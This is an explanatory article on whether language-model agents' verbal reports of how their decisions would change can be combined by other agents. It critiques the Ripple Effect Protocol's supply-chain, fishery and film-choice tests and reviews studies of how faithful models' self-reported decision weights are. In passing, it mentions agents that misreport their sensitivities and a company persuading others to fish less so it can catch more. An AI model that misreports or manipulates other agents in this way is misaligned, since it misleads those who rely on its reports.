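# Turning the verbal sensitivity reports of language-model agents into signals that other agents can combine

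## What is a verbal sensitivity report, and what would other agents do with it?

A language model is a program that produces text. It becomes an agent when software shows it the state of an environment, lets it pick an action, and carries out that action. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent by this loop of perceiving, deciding and acting. An agent might order stock for a shop or choose a product for a customer. When several agents run parts of one process, often for different owners, a good choice for one depends on what the others will do, so they send each other messages.

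A verbal sensitivity report is a message in which an agent states how its decision would change if some condition changed, such as "if demand rises 10%, I would order 15 more units". *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a coordination scheme built on statements like this, and most of the real reports quoted below come from that paper. The open question is whether other agents can treat these statements as quantities to add, average or plan around.

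### A decision, a reason and a sensitivity

In an example from Chopra and colleagues, an ordinary message between two agents in a supply chain reads "Ordering 12 units because inventory is low." It gives a decision and a reason, so the supplier knows what to ship this week and has some idea why. But if a retailer places an unusually large order and attributes it to a local spike in demand, the supplier still cannot tell whether the next order will fall back or stay high.

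We can think of the agent's order as a function of conditions such as demand, stock and the supplier's capacity. The decision is the function's value under today's conditions, and the reason is an input that supposedly mattered to that decision. A sensitivity describes how the order would change if those conditions changed slightly, which a supplier needs to know to plan for future conditions.

### Slope, elasticity and threshold

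Sensitivity, then, is how much an agent's decision changes when one condition changes by a stated amount and the rest stay put. Suppose an agent faces demand of 100 units, orders 120, and states that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. (Chopra and colleagues supply the 120, the 10% and the 15. The demand of 100 is an extra assumption, to make the arithmetic possible.) There are two usual ways to write this as a number:

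- The slope is the change in the order divided by the change in demand: 15 / 10 = 1.5 units ordered per unit of demand.
- The elasticity is the percentage change in the order divided by the percentage change in demand: 12.5% / 10% = 1.25.

A listener can work out the elasticity from the message and the order alone. To work out the slope, the listener also needs to know the demand the agent started from. At a demand of 200, the same message would imply a slope of 0.75. Elasticities have no units, so they are easy to compare across agents, but a wholesaler loading a truck needs quantities in units of goods.

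Neither figure is a good guide to large changes. If demand doubled, a straight line through the agent's two points gives an order of 270, and a constant-elasticity curve through the same points gives about 283. An agent with a small warehouse might order no more than 150. The statement also doesn't cover a fall in demand, since an agent that adds 15 units when demand rises might not cut 15 when it falls.

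An agent's sensitivity to one factor also depends on the other conditions. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), agents responded to price far more strongly when the products had matching ratings. A sensitivity report is therefore incomplete unless it states the baseline conditions.

Some decisions change all at once. An agent choosing between two suppliers will ignore most small price changes and then switch. The useful quantity is then the threshold, the value of the condition at which the decision changes. Government economists have long used the same idea. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) defines a switching value as the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money.

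HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) illustrates both ideas with an imaginary project whose net value to society is £582,000. If equipment costs were 20% above forecast, the net value would fall by £75,000 to £507,000, which is a slope. If the initial investment rose from £2 million to £2,582,000, the net value would reach zero, which is a threshold. When the net value changes in a straight line, a threshold can be calculated from the slope and the starting value. At £75,000 for each 20%, equipment costs would have to overrun by about 155% for the net value to reach zero. This calculation fails if the net value jumps as costs rise.

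Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured thresholds for shopping agents. They showed a model two matched products, added a cue to one of them (a sales line such as "Recommended by audio experts"), and raised that product's price in steps of up to 26% to find the premium at which the model chose it only half the time. In six of the cue conditions, the model chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the premium that reduced this to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An agent that reported only "I would still choose it" would hide that difference. Because every threshold was a percentage of price, they could also compare an expert's endorsement with a claim about sales on the same scale, as anyone combining reports would want to do.

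### What real reports contain

Agents do not usually report their sensitivities as slopes. The wordings in this table come from Chopra and colleagues, except for the threshold, which is made up for illustration.

| Kind of report | Wording | What it settles | What the listener must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric conditional | "If demand increases by 10%, increase order by 15 units" | Direction and size of the response | Current order for an elasticity, current demand for a slope |
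| Derivative | "∂U/∂price = −0.8" | Direction, and a figure | The units of the figure |
| Threshold | "Above $12 a unit I would change supplier" | The switching point | How much the agent would buy on either side of it |
| Ranking | "Price matters more than timing" | Which of two sensitivities is larger, on some scale | The scale, and both sizes |
| Intensity word | "strongly budget constrained" | Direction | Size, and whether it is a slope or a limit |
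| Diagnosis | "Current spike seems temporary" | Nothing about the decision directly | How the agent treats temporary spikes |

Only the numeric conditional and the threshold give a number that another agent could use more or less as it stands, and even a report that contains numbers may leave out something needed to use them. In the message about 15 units, the agent also promises 5 units fewer if upstream capacity improves, but it doesn't say how large the improvement would have to be, so another agent can't calculate a rate of change. The derivative is hard to compare across agents because U stands for the agent's utility, its own score for how good an outcome is. A derivative of −0.8 from one agent may describe the same reluctance to pay as −0.4 from another.

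Whether an agent ranks timing above price can depend on the amounts being compared. Suppose an agent loses 2 points of utility for every extra dollar and 6 for every hour of delay. Timing matters more when an hour is compared with one dollar, but price matters more when an hour is compared with ten. The phrase "strongly budget constrained" is ambiguous in a different way. It could mean that the agent's interest falls steeply with every dollar, or that the agent doesn't mind the price until it reaches a ceiling, at which point the agent drops out. Those two agents would behave quite differently at a price one dollar below the ceiling.

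A diagnosis is not strictly a sensitivity report, because it concerns the world rather than the decision, but it can be more useful than a number. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. Exchanging those probabilities gives the agents no new information, while exchanging the connector types shows them whether the order matches. In a fuller version of the task, the best rule for pooling exact probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, and a model that received the underlying facts got all 60 right. Turning every message into a number may therefore discard the information other agents need.

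### What other agents could do with the number

The simplest use is prediction. If three retailers report that they would order 15, 10 and 5 extra units after a 10% rise in demand, their wholesaler can expect orders for 30 extra units when that rise affects all three. Agents could also combine reports into a coordination variable, a shared quantity such as a target stock level that all of them consult before deciding.

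Slopes multiply along a chain. If each of four stages from shop to factory raises its own order by 1.5 units for every extra unit ordered from it, ten more units of customer demand become about 51 extra units at the factory. This growth in swings up a supply chain is called the bullwhip effect. Agents that knew each other's slopes could predict it, but they would need to know the slopes fairly accurately. If the true slope at each stage were 1.2, the factory would face about 21 extra units, so overstating each slope by a quarter more than doubles the forecast.

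Engineers already have methods for coordinating through small signals of this sort. Distributed optimisation splits a large problem among several computers, or nodes, that each know only their own part. *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) starts with two subsystems that each have private variables and share one variable, y. A coordinator fixes y. Each subsystem finds the plan that minimises its own objective for that y and returns only a gradient, the rate at which that minimum would change if y changed. The coordinator adds the gradients, moves y a step in the direction that lowers the combined objective, and repeats.

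Suppose two factories share a warehouse of size y. One more square metre would save the first factory £3 a week and cost the second £1. The gradients of their costs are −3 and +1, which sum to −2, so the warehouse should grow, and neither factory has had to disclose its production plan to establish this.

In a second version of the method, the coordinator announces a price for the shared resource, and each subsystem replies with the quantity it would use or supply at that price. The coordinator then raises the price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. Boyd, Parikh and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, describe each round as a gather, which collects the mismatch between supply and demand, followed by a broadcast, which sends out the new price.

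Agents share sensitivities rather than plans partly because the messages are smaller. Private plans can have thousands of entries, while the shared variable has only a few. In the wireless network of *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026), a base station broadcasts an 8-bit price and each agent answers with a 16-bit request. Having every agent report all its relevant options, so that the station could compute the exact optimum, used more signalling than it saved. Sharing sensitivities also lets the subsystems work in parallel, without a central planner that has all the information. Some methods share both sensitivities and plans. In the Push–Pull algorithm, as *Distributed Optimization with Quantized Gradient Descent* (2022) describes it, each node sends gradient information to its neighbours and fetches their decision variables.

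*SOLID* (2025) extends price signals to language models. A coordinator sends the current plan and a set of prices to optimisation programs and language-model agents, collects the decisions each would prefer, and reconciles them into a new plan.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to sentences. The methods need numbers, in units that make addition meaningful, and their usual guarantees need convex costs (roughly, costs with a single valley, so that stepping downhill leads to the best point). Chopra and colleagues add that such methods assume shared global objectives. That is true of the standard setting in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (2017), where all nodes look for the point that minimises their average cost, but it isn't true of every setting. *Scalable Distributed Learning-Based MPC for Heterogeneous Consumer-Prosumer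 Building Aggregations* (2026) covers buildings that keep private objectives and share only a constraint. Even so, these methods typically minimise the sum of everyone's costs, and competing firms have no particular reason to want that.

Sensitivity reports also differ from the gradients in these methods in a way that better wording would not fix. The gradients are changes in cost, while a sensitivity report gives a change in a decision. The warehouse's −3 and +1 show which way to move, because both are in pounds per square metre and lower cost is better. A report of "1.5 more units ordered per unit of demand" gives no such direction, because it predicts what an agent will do but not whether anyone would be better off as a result. Chopra and colleagues describe their updates as a generalised gradient step, but the resemblance is more in the form of the formula than in what the terms mean.

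### Where error enters

Between an agent's behaviour and a signal that others can use there are three steps, and each can go wrong separately.

1. **From behaviour to words.** The agent says it would order 15 more units. Run again at a demand of 110, it orders 126, which is only 6 more. The statement was off by 9 units before anyone read it. Faithfulness is the term for how far a model's account of its decision matches what in fact drives the decision.
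2. **From words to a number.** Suppose the agent had written "quite a bit more" instead. One listener takes that as 10% and another as 30%, which is 12 units or 36.
3. **From many reports to one signal.** A coordinator averages "15 more" from one agent with "5 fewer" from another and gets 5 more. If the first figure was about demand and the second about capacity, the result describes nobody's behaviour under any condition.

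Current message standards do little to settle what a phrase like "quite a bit more" means. Yuan and colleagues compared 18 agent protocols and found increasingly mature support for delivering and formatting messages, but few mechanisms for asking what a message meant or checking that the resulting action fits the intended meaning. Even an accurate signal does not always help the agent that receives it. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a simulated supply chain five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its volatility. Costs fell by 69% for GPT-4o mini, an older model, but more advanced models did worse than when they saw only the current week's demand.

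### The standard for judging a report

To find that a report is wrong by 9 units, we compare it with the measured sensitivity, which we get by changing the condition, running the agent again, and comparing its decisions. In the example, the measured sensitivity is the average order at a demand of 110 minus the average order at 100, divided by 10. Researchers already estimate the sensitivities of shopping agents from behaviour in this way. The experiments in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) randomise prices, ratings and positions on the page, so that a change in the agent's choices can be attributed to the change in the listing.

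The word "average" matters because the same agent does not always decide the same way in the same situation. Long and colleagues ran three models 30 times each through an identical 25-week game, and the standard deviation of total cost was between 26% and 52% of the mean. If single orders had a standard deviation of 10 units, the difference between one run at each demand level would have a standard deviation of about 14 units, nearly as large as the 15-unit effect. With 30 independent runs at each level, the difference between the averages would have a standard deviation of under 3 units.

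People's behaviour can also be better evidence than their statements. HM Treasury tells its analysts to use what people say they would pay only when they lack robust data on what people actually do, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. Comparing an agent's report with its measured sensitivity tests the report's accuracy, not the agent's judgement. If the agent's order rises by about 15 when demand goes from 100 to 110, its report was accurate, even if ordering 15 more units was foolish.

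## How does a protocol built on such reports work, and what did its tests show?

The Ripple Effect Protocol, which Chopra and colleagues published in October 2025, is software that wraps around an existing agent. The agent still makes its own decisions, using a language model or fixed rules. The protocol sends a sensitivity report with each decision and uses the reports it receives to adjust the coordination variables the agent consults before deciding again. These variables are target stock levels in a supply chain, catch quotas in a fishery, and the price and time for a group choosing a film screening.

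### One round of the protocol

The agents form a network, and each one exchanges messages only with its neighbours. A round has four steps:

1. Agent i receives a decision dⱼ and a sensitivity report sⱼ from each neighbour j.
2. The agent looks at its coordination variables θᵢ and its private constraints cᵢ (a budget, for instance) and produces a decision and a report together: (dᵢ, sᵢ) = πᵢ(θᵢ, cᵢ). Here π stands for whatever reasoning the agent uses.
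3. The protocol combines the neighbours' reports and updates the agent's coordination variables.
4. If the whole group has to settle on one proposal, the protocol takes the median of each coordination variable across all agents.

The formula for step 3 is:

θᵢ(next round) = θᵢ(this round) + Agg(sⱼ for every neighbour j)

Agg is the aggregation rule. Neighbours send their decisions along with their reports, but the decisions don't appear in this formula. A report affects distant agents only by changing the variables of the agents in between, which changes the reports those agents send next. In a chain of four agents, the retailer's report takes three rounds to affect the factory's variables.

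Step 4 takes the median of each variable separately, which Chopra and colleagues call a coordinate-wise median. Suppose three agents hold the values $10 at 6 p.m., $12 at 9 p.m. and $20 at 7 p.m. The median is $12 at 7 p.m. The high value of $20 does not pull the price up, but no agent proposed this combination. The calculation needs every agent's values, so something has to collect them from the whole network, even though the agents communicate only with their neighbours.

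Whoever deploys the protocol chooses between two versions of the aggregation rule in a configuration setting. The numerical version treats each report as a derivative and combines the reports with a rule such as a weighted average. In the textual version, a language model uses a task-specific prompt template to read the neighbours' reports as prose and produce the new values. Chopra and colleagues liken the textual version to TextGrad, a method that improves an AI system with written feedback instead of gradients.

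Their paper doesn't include the prompt templates or the exact numerical rule used in the experiments, so readers can't tell how "If demand increases by 10%, increase order by 15 units" becomes a new value for the target inventory or the "order adjustment factor", the other supply-chain variable.

### Why the update is not a gradient step

Chopra and colleagues also write the update in a second form, the generalised gradient step mentioned earlier:

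θᵢ(next round) = θᵢ(this round) − η × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the combined signal from the neighbours, and the step size η controls how far the variables move. This formula subtracts the combined reports, whereas the earlier one adds them. The correct sign depends on what the reports measure. In the film task, an agent can report ∂U/∂price = −0.8, meaning that its utility falls by 0.8 for each extra dollar. Suppose the proposed price is $12, the step size is 1 and every neighbour reports the same figure. Adding lowers the price to $11.20, which they all prefer, while subtracting raises it to $12.80, which is worse for everyone. The two formulas would agree if the aggregation rule reversed the sign in one of them, but Chopra and colleagues use the same name for the rule in both and mention no reversal.

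That would be easy to fix. The supply-chain reports have a deeper problem, because they describe decisions. Suppose a wholesaler's two neighbours say they would order 15 and 5 more units if demand rose by 10%. Adding the average, 10, to a target stock of 200 gives 210, but this treats the 10% rise as though it had already happened. To forecast from these reports, the wholesaler has to scale them by the change it expects. If it expects demand to rise by 2%, a fifth of the stated 10%, it should prepare for 4 extra units from the two neighbours together.

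Getting a gradient out of them takes a different ingredient. *Double Momentum Method for Lower-Level Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2024) sets out the chain rule for problems in which one party sets a value x and another responds with its best decision y*(x). With a single variable on each side, the slope of the overall objective F is:

dF/dx = ∂f/∂x + (dy*/dx) × (∂f/∂y)

The term ∂f/∂x is the direct effect of x on the objective. In a sensitivity report, an agent states the response dy*/dx but not the last factor, ∂f/∂y, which is the effect on the objective of one more unit of the agent's decision.

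Suppose a supplier publishes a demand forecast, x, and a retailer orders 1.5 more units for each unit added to the forecast. The objective is the total cost of the supply chain, and we ignore any direct effect of the forecast on that cost. If each extra unit ordered avoids £2 of lost sales, the product is 1.5 × −£2 = −£3, so raising the forecast lowers the total cost. If each extra unit instead costs £2 to store, the retailer's sensitivity report is the same, but the product is +£3 and the forecast should be lowered.

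The film reports are closer to real gradients than a report about customer demand is. They give the change in utility with respect to the price, which the group can set, whereas no agent in the chain controls customer demand.

Decision slopes also carry no information about how much is at stake. *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2026) breaks the response down into second derivatives of the responding agent's own cost, g. With one variable on each side, this amounts to:

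dy*/dx = −(∂²g/∂x∂y) / (∂²g/∂y²)

If every cost the agent faces were a million times larger, the top and bottom of this fraction would grow by the same factor and the slope would stay the same. An agent with £10 at risk can therefore truthfully send the same report as one with £10 million at risk, and a coordinator that averages the two reports cannot tell whose response matters more.

For an agent's own cost, the response drops out of the chain rule. At the agent's best decision, a very small change in its order neither raises nor lowers its cost, so the last factor is zero and only the direct effect remains. Economists call this the envelope theorem. It also explains why the two factories sharing a warehouse, in the distributed optimisation example, could coordinate by reporting what an extra square metre was worth to them, without reporting how their production plans would change. The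 gradients that engineers exchange and the sensitivities that this protocol exchanges are separate terms of the same formula.

Price-based methods, which Chopra and colleagues count among the protocol's forerunners, don't need decision slopes either. In lecture notes on optimisation, Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg (2021) update the price by adding a step size times Ax − b, where Ax is the amount the agents' decisions use and b is the amount available. If three agents ask for 40, 50 and 30 units when 100 are available, the excess is 20, and a step size of 0.1 raises the price by 2. This update depends on the agents' decisions. Agents in the Ripple Effect Protocol also send their decisions, but its update formula doesn't use them.

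The protocol could still work. A retailer's slope matters to its supplier because the supplier's costs depend on the retailer's orders. The supplier, as the receiving agent, knows roughly what an extra unit costs to make, so it could supply the missing factor. A language model that merges the reports might also supply it from general knowledge, for example by reasoning that a temporary spike does not justify a higher stock target. But the quality of the signal would then depend on the model's judgement about supply chains, and the analogy with gradient descent would explain little of that quality.

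### The Beer Game

Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol in three simulations. Every agent ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024, at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps random variation between replies low. The standard design was 20 rounds, with 3 to 5 trials per configuration. In the baseline, agents shared their decisions and free-form reasons. The researchers call this baseline A2A, after Google's Agent2Agent messaging protocol, because it resembles how agents use such protocols today.

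The Beer Game is a management exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain, and in every round each player decides how much to order from the next one up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and goods typically take two weeks to arrive. Players who forget the goods already on their way keep ordering to cover the same shortage, and two weeks later they are overstocked. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a player's usual cost per round as h × max(I, 0) − s × min(I, 0), where I is the player's inventory, which is negative when the player owes goods, h is the cost of holding a unit and s is the cost of owing one. With h at $1 and s at $2, five spare units cost $5 and five owed units cost $10.

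Chopra and colleagues doubled customer demand in round 4 and added up the costs of the whole chain:

| Version | Total cost | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (decisions and reasons) | $7,300 | – |
| Protocol, numerical aggregation | $4,680 | 36% lower |
| Protocol, textual aggregation | $4,251 | 42% lower |

With the protocol, orders settled within 3 to 4 rounds of the shock, compared with more than 10 in the baseline. Chopra and colleagues attribute the textual version's advantage to nuances that are lost in numbers, such as the difference between a brief disturbance and a lasting shift. This is plausible, but numerical aggregation achieved about 86% of the saving, and the remaining $429 may not be a real difference.

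The reason is that results vary between identical runs of the game. Chopra and colleagues give each cost as a single figure, without its spread. Even if the standard deviation were 13% of the mean, the low end of what Long and colleagues found, the difference between the averages of five trials each would have a standard error of about $370. The saving over the baseline is better supported. If the standard deviation were 26%, as it was for the steadiest of the three models described earlier, the saving would be about three standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. At 52%, the figure for the least steady model, it would be only about one and a half.

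Sensitivity reports don't describe some of this variation. Long and colleagues ran the game repeatedly with customer demand fixed at 4 units in every round. Orders still differed between runs, a little at the retailer and much more further up the chain. A slope shows how orders change with demand, but here demand didn't change. In tests with changing demand, they had each agent take a majority vote over 10 or 100 sampled decisions, which didn't steady the system. They attribute this to the agents' lack of a stable ordering policy, with habits such as overreacting to backlogs. Even an honest agent of this kind might be unable to report its sensitivity accurately, because it has no steady response to describe.

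Chopra and colleagues also did not compare their protocol with a tougher baseline, sharing plain facts with the agents. Long and colleagues had a central program send every agent the current week's customer demand and nothing else. Total cost fell by 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. Jiang and colleagues ran each of their configurations 32 times and showed agents the stock and backlogs of the other stages. The average variance of orders fell by 49% for DeepSeek-V3 agents and 56% for GPT-5 agents, although the medians fell less, by 41% and 14%. These games differ from the one Chopra and colleagues ran, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that sharing plain facts can remove a good part of the problem.

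Changing the model can matter even more. When Long and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, costs fell by 70% without any added communication. It is unclear how much a protocol tested on a 2024 model would help agents that already order more sensibly.

Four months after the paper, Chopra (2026), writing alone in *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, calculated that a central controller with full information could achieve a cost of $2,619 in the Beer Game. The protocol narrowed the gap to this benchmark but did not close it. The share of the gap it closed can't be reliably calculated from this figure and the $4,251 and $7,300 above, because the article doesn't give the number of rounds or the cost parameters, or otherwise show that the two set-ups match.

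### Fishbanks

In Fishbanks, several fishing companies share one ocean, and each decides how many boats to send out every season. More boats bring in more fish now, but the stock regrows slowly and collapses if everyone fishes hard. Each company gains by fishing while the others hold back, a conflict of interest that members of a supply chain mostly don't have.

The paper's results are averages over five trials with 12 agents and 8 seasons. Compared with the baseline, the protocol improved a sustainability index by 25.2%, the health of the fish population by 28.9% and a coordination score by 16.1%. Baseline companies ended with a 2.5% loss, which companies using the protocol avoided. Chopra and colleagues describe the outcome as a delayed collapse, in which the index stayed above its viability threshold for two seasons longer than in the baseline.

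In the February 2026 runs, which used six agents over 35 rounds, both groups overfished immediately and drove the stock from about 2,500 to under 200. In the baseline group, it never recovered and remained at 29. With the protocol, it rebounded to 701, and when the agents overfished again, they cut back together and the stock recovered again. The protocol group caught 4,480 fish in total, compared with 3,454 for the baseline, and made a profit of $44,100, compared with $25,324. Chopra attributes this to timing. Most baseline agents did eventually cut back, but at different times, so when one company held back, another could take advantage.

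These figures can't be used to extend the paper's results to a longer horizon, because the two simulations differ in their measures and number of companies, and Chopra states neither the model nor the number of runs. An eight-season game may end before any recovery could begin, or the two simulations may use different rules for regrowth.

The reports in this game are also the least numerical. One example from the paper, "We can maintain a conservative fleet size if others do the same", doesn't specify how many boats count as conservative or how many other companies have to join in. If every company sends that message, they could all fish heavily or all hold back without contradicting it. The messages express willingness, but the group still needs a way to choose a fleet size and when to adopt it. A shared quota could provide that even if the reports behind it were vague.

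Results in games of this type depend heavily on the model. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reviews GovSim, a related simulation that includes a fishery, in which only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. Most failures came from not thinking through the long-term consequences of taking too much.

### Choosing a film

In the third task, each agent represents a person with a budget and a schedule, and the group must agree on a price and a time for a film. Each agent sends its choice and sensitivities, and the protocol adjusts the proposed price and time. The agents then vote on the new proposal, and the median sets the next one.

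With 20 agents, the protocol passed 70% agreement, the threshold for convergence, in round 4 on a fully connected network, round 6 on a 30% sparse network and round 9 on a 60% sparse network. Agreement ended between 70% and 75%. The baseline never exceeded 35%, even on the fully connected network. Chopra and colleagues attribute the result to sensitivities spreading from neighbour to neighbour despite the missing connections.

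The median is another possible explanation. It uses the values of all agents, connected or not, so it can spread information across the whole network in a single round. Chopra and colleagues say that the baseline had the same consensus rules, but also that it had no mechanism to align the full network. If the baseline lacked the median, the experiment tested the median and the sensitivity reports together. If the baseline did use a median, it is unclear which values went into it, since baseline agents had no coordination variables.

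The paper also extends this task from 5 to 200 agents. The protocol converged at every size, while the baseline took 7 to 10 rounds in groups of up to 20 and failed to converge in larger ones. At 200 agents, sharing sensitivities took 3% of the running time, running the language models took 38%, and waiting took the remaining 59%. These results are decent evidence that sharing sensitivities adds little running time, but weaker evidence that the outcomes are good. A group can converge quickly on a screening that most of its members dislike, and Chopra and colleagues report how many agents agreed and how quickly, but not how well the chosen price and time suited them.

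### What the tests leave open

Several of the paper's figures don't fit together:

| Quantity | In one place | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in Fishbanks | 5 to 8 | 12 |
| Length of each simulation | 20 rounds | 8 seasons in Fishbanks |
| Rounds to converge, 5 to 200 agents | 3 to 9 | 3 to 15 |
| Baseline with 20 agents choosing a film | Converges in 7 to 10 rounds | Never exceeds 35% agreement |
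| Improvement over the baseline | 41% to 100% in all three tasks | 16% to 29% in Fishbanks |

Some of these discrepancies may be harmless. The set-up section could describe an earlier design, and the film experiments could use different definitions of convergence. But they make it hard to tell which experiment produced which number. The published code might have resolved them. In March 2026, the GitHub page of AgentTorch, the software project behind the protocol, listed a public repository for the protocol. It was the only one of the six featured repositories without a programming language label. GitHub adds that label automatically when it detects code, so the repository may have held little or no code.

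No other group appears to have published a replication. Chopra's 2026 article describes the paper as covering adversarial behaviour and privacy constraints, but the October 2025 text contains no experiments on either, so there may be a later version. The October text assumes that agents cooperate and act synchronously, and it leaves agents that misreport their sensitivities to future work. Cooperation is a strong assumption in Fishbanks, because a company that persuades the others to fish less can catch more itself.

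A larger gap is that the tests do not isolate what caused the improvements. Chopra and colleagues attribute the differences solely to structured sensitivity sharing, because the model, the network and the messaging were the same in both conditions. But besides receiving different messages, agents using the protocol had a coordination variable, such as a target stock level, to anchor their orders. They also had to write down what they would do under other conditions, which could improve their decisions even if nobody read what they wrote. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* mentions an experiment in which agents managed a shared resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences.

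Fairly cheap experiments could separate these explanations. One group of agents could write sensitivity reports that the software never delivers. Another could receive a sensible fixed target that isn't based on reports. In the most informative test, the software could shuffle the reports so that each agent receives statements written by a different agent in a different round. If costs stayed near $4,251 with shuffled reports, the savings would not be due to the reports' content.

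Even a good result in the shuffling test would not show whether the reports were accurate, because Chopra and colleagues never compared a report with a measured sensitivity. They could have done so in their simulation by rerunning agents from the same position under the conditions the agents had named. Lower costs would not show accuracy either. If every agent overstated its response by half, a language model merging the reports might still choose a reasonable stock target, and the chain would run more cheaply even though every report was wrong.

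## Can a model say how much each factor weighs in its decisions?

No one has checked the reports in the Ripple Effect Protocol against behaviour, but several groups have checked simpler statements about how much each feature of the options counts in a choice. An agent choosing a supplier, for example, might report that price counts for 60 and delivery time for 30. Researchers call the figures that actually govern its choices attribute weights, and can estimate them by observing many choices. A stated weight is a sensitivity report of a sort, because an attribute weight determines how far the odds of a choice move when the feature changes. But a supply chain needs reports of how many more units an agent would order, and the studies in this section covered only choices between options.

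### Recovering the weights from choices

Suppose an agent makes several hundred choices between two suppliers, A and B. For each pair, we record how much better A is on each feature (d₁, d₂ and so on) and then find the weights that best fit the choices:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. Each b is the weight of one feature, except b₀, which measures any tendency to favour whichever option is called A. If b₀ is zero and reliability has a weight of 0.8, the agent will choose a supplier that is one step more reliable than an otherwise identical one about 69% of the time. This method is called logistic regression. An experimenter who assigns the features at random can also measure a feature's influence by subtracting how often an option wins with a low rating from how often it wins with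 a high one.

Weights recovered this way reflect real regularities in a model's choices. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated 87 weights for each of 21 models that judge which of two answers is better. When they estimated the weights separately from each half of a model's data, the reliability was between .91 and .99. They add that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) found that fitted weights predicted about 80% of choices on new problems.

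Regression weights have no natural unit. An erratic agent gets smaller weights on every factor than a steady agent with the same priorities. Researchers therefore usually compare stated and measured weights by correlation or rank, neither of which depends on their overall scale.

### Random preferences trained into GPT-4o

A model can give a sensible answer about how it weighs the features of a flat without knowing anything about itself, because most people want more space for less money. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

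The researchers invented 100 choosers, each making one type of purchase. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo, and Thor for a refrigerator. Each chooser weighed five attributes, with each weight set at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser, or 5,000 in all. The training data did not include the weights.

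To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each chooser and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. In separate conversations, the models saw pairs of options and reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute without stating a decision, so they had no choices of their own to look back at. The researchers averaged ten of these reports for each chooser.

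The fine-tuned models' stated weights correlated with their actual weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, the researchers asked the ordinary versions of both models, which had never seen the choosers' decisions, the same questions. The ordinary models' answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' actual weights at only .10 and −.01, so common sense explains very little of the result.

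Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights more accurately. They gave them the correct weights for half of the choosers as example answers, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The correlations rose to .74 and .75.

In a final experiment, the models chose on behalf of 100 characters who had not appeared in training, so they had to rely on their own ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on accurate reports helped here too, raising the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

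This last gain matters most for working agents, whose preferences are not randomly assigned, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Common sense shapes both a model's native choices and its reports, so the two can agree without any self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues did not test how well GPT-4o's reports matched GPT-4o-mini's decision weights, which would have shown how much agreement general knowledge can produce. The training may have improved the models' knowledge of how they weigh each factor, or it may have taught them to express sensible opinions as better-spaced numbers.

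Other researchers have since reported gains from similar training. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), the training data recorded whether a model's answer changed when one piece of information was removed. Training on this data improved the model's account of which information it had used.

### What a correlation of .54 is worth

Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that the stated and actual weights have in common, which is about 29% at .54. A listener who has to act on the number may care more about the error that remains:

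| Whose reports | Correlation | Variance shared | Error left, if no report = 100% | Chance of ranking two factors correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained in reporting | .54 | 29% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, trained in reporting | .74 | 55% | 67% | 77% |
| People, best published result | about .80 | 64% | 60% | 80% |

The correlations come from Plunkett and colleagues, who cite the human figure from earlier work. The last two columns are calculated assuming bell-shaped distributions and a listener who already knows how to rescale the reports. Without a report, the listener would assume every factor has an average weight and rank two factors correctly half the time. GPT-4o's reports before training remove only about a sixth of the listener's typical error. They are more useful for judging which of two factors matters more, but a listener relying on them would still be wrong about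 one time in three.

The correlation of .54 could be too low or too high for a working agent. The researchers estimated each set of actual weights from only 50 choices, and noise in those estimates lowers the correlation. If the estimates had a reliability of .8, the correlation without that noise would be about .60. But each stated weight was an average of ten reports, whereas an agent in a protocol would probably send only one, which is likely to be noisier.

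A correlation also doesn't show whether the reported weights are the right size. If GPT-4o doubled every weight it reported, the correlation would still be .54, but a coordinator that added GPT-4o's reports to those of other agents would give GPT-4o twice the influence it should have.

### Twelve models choosing hotels

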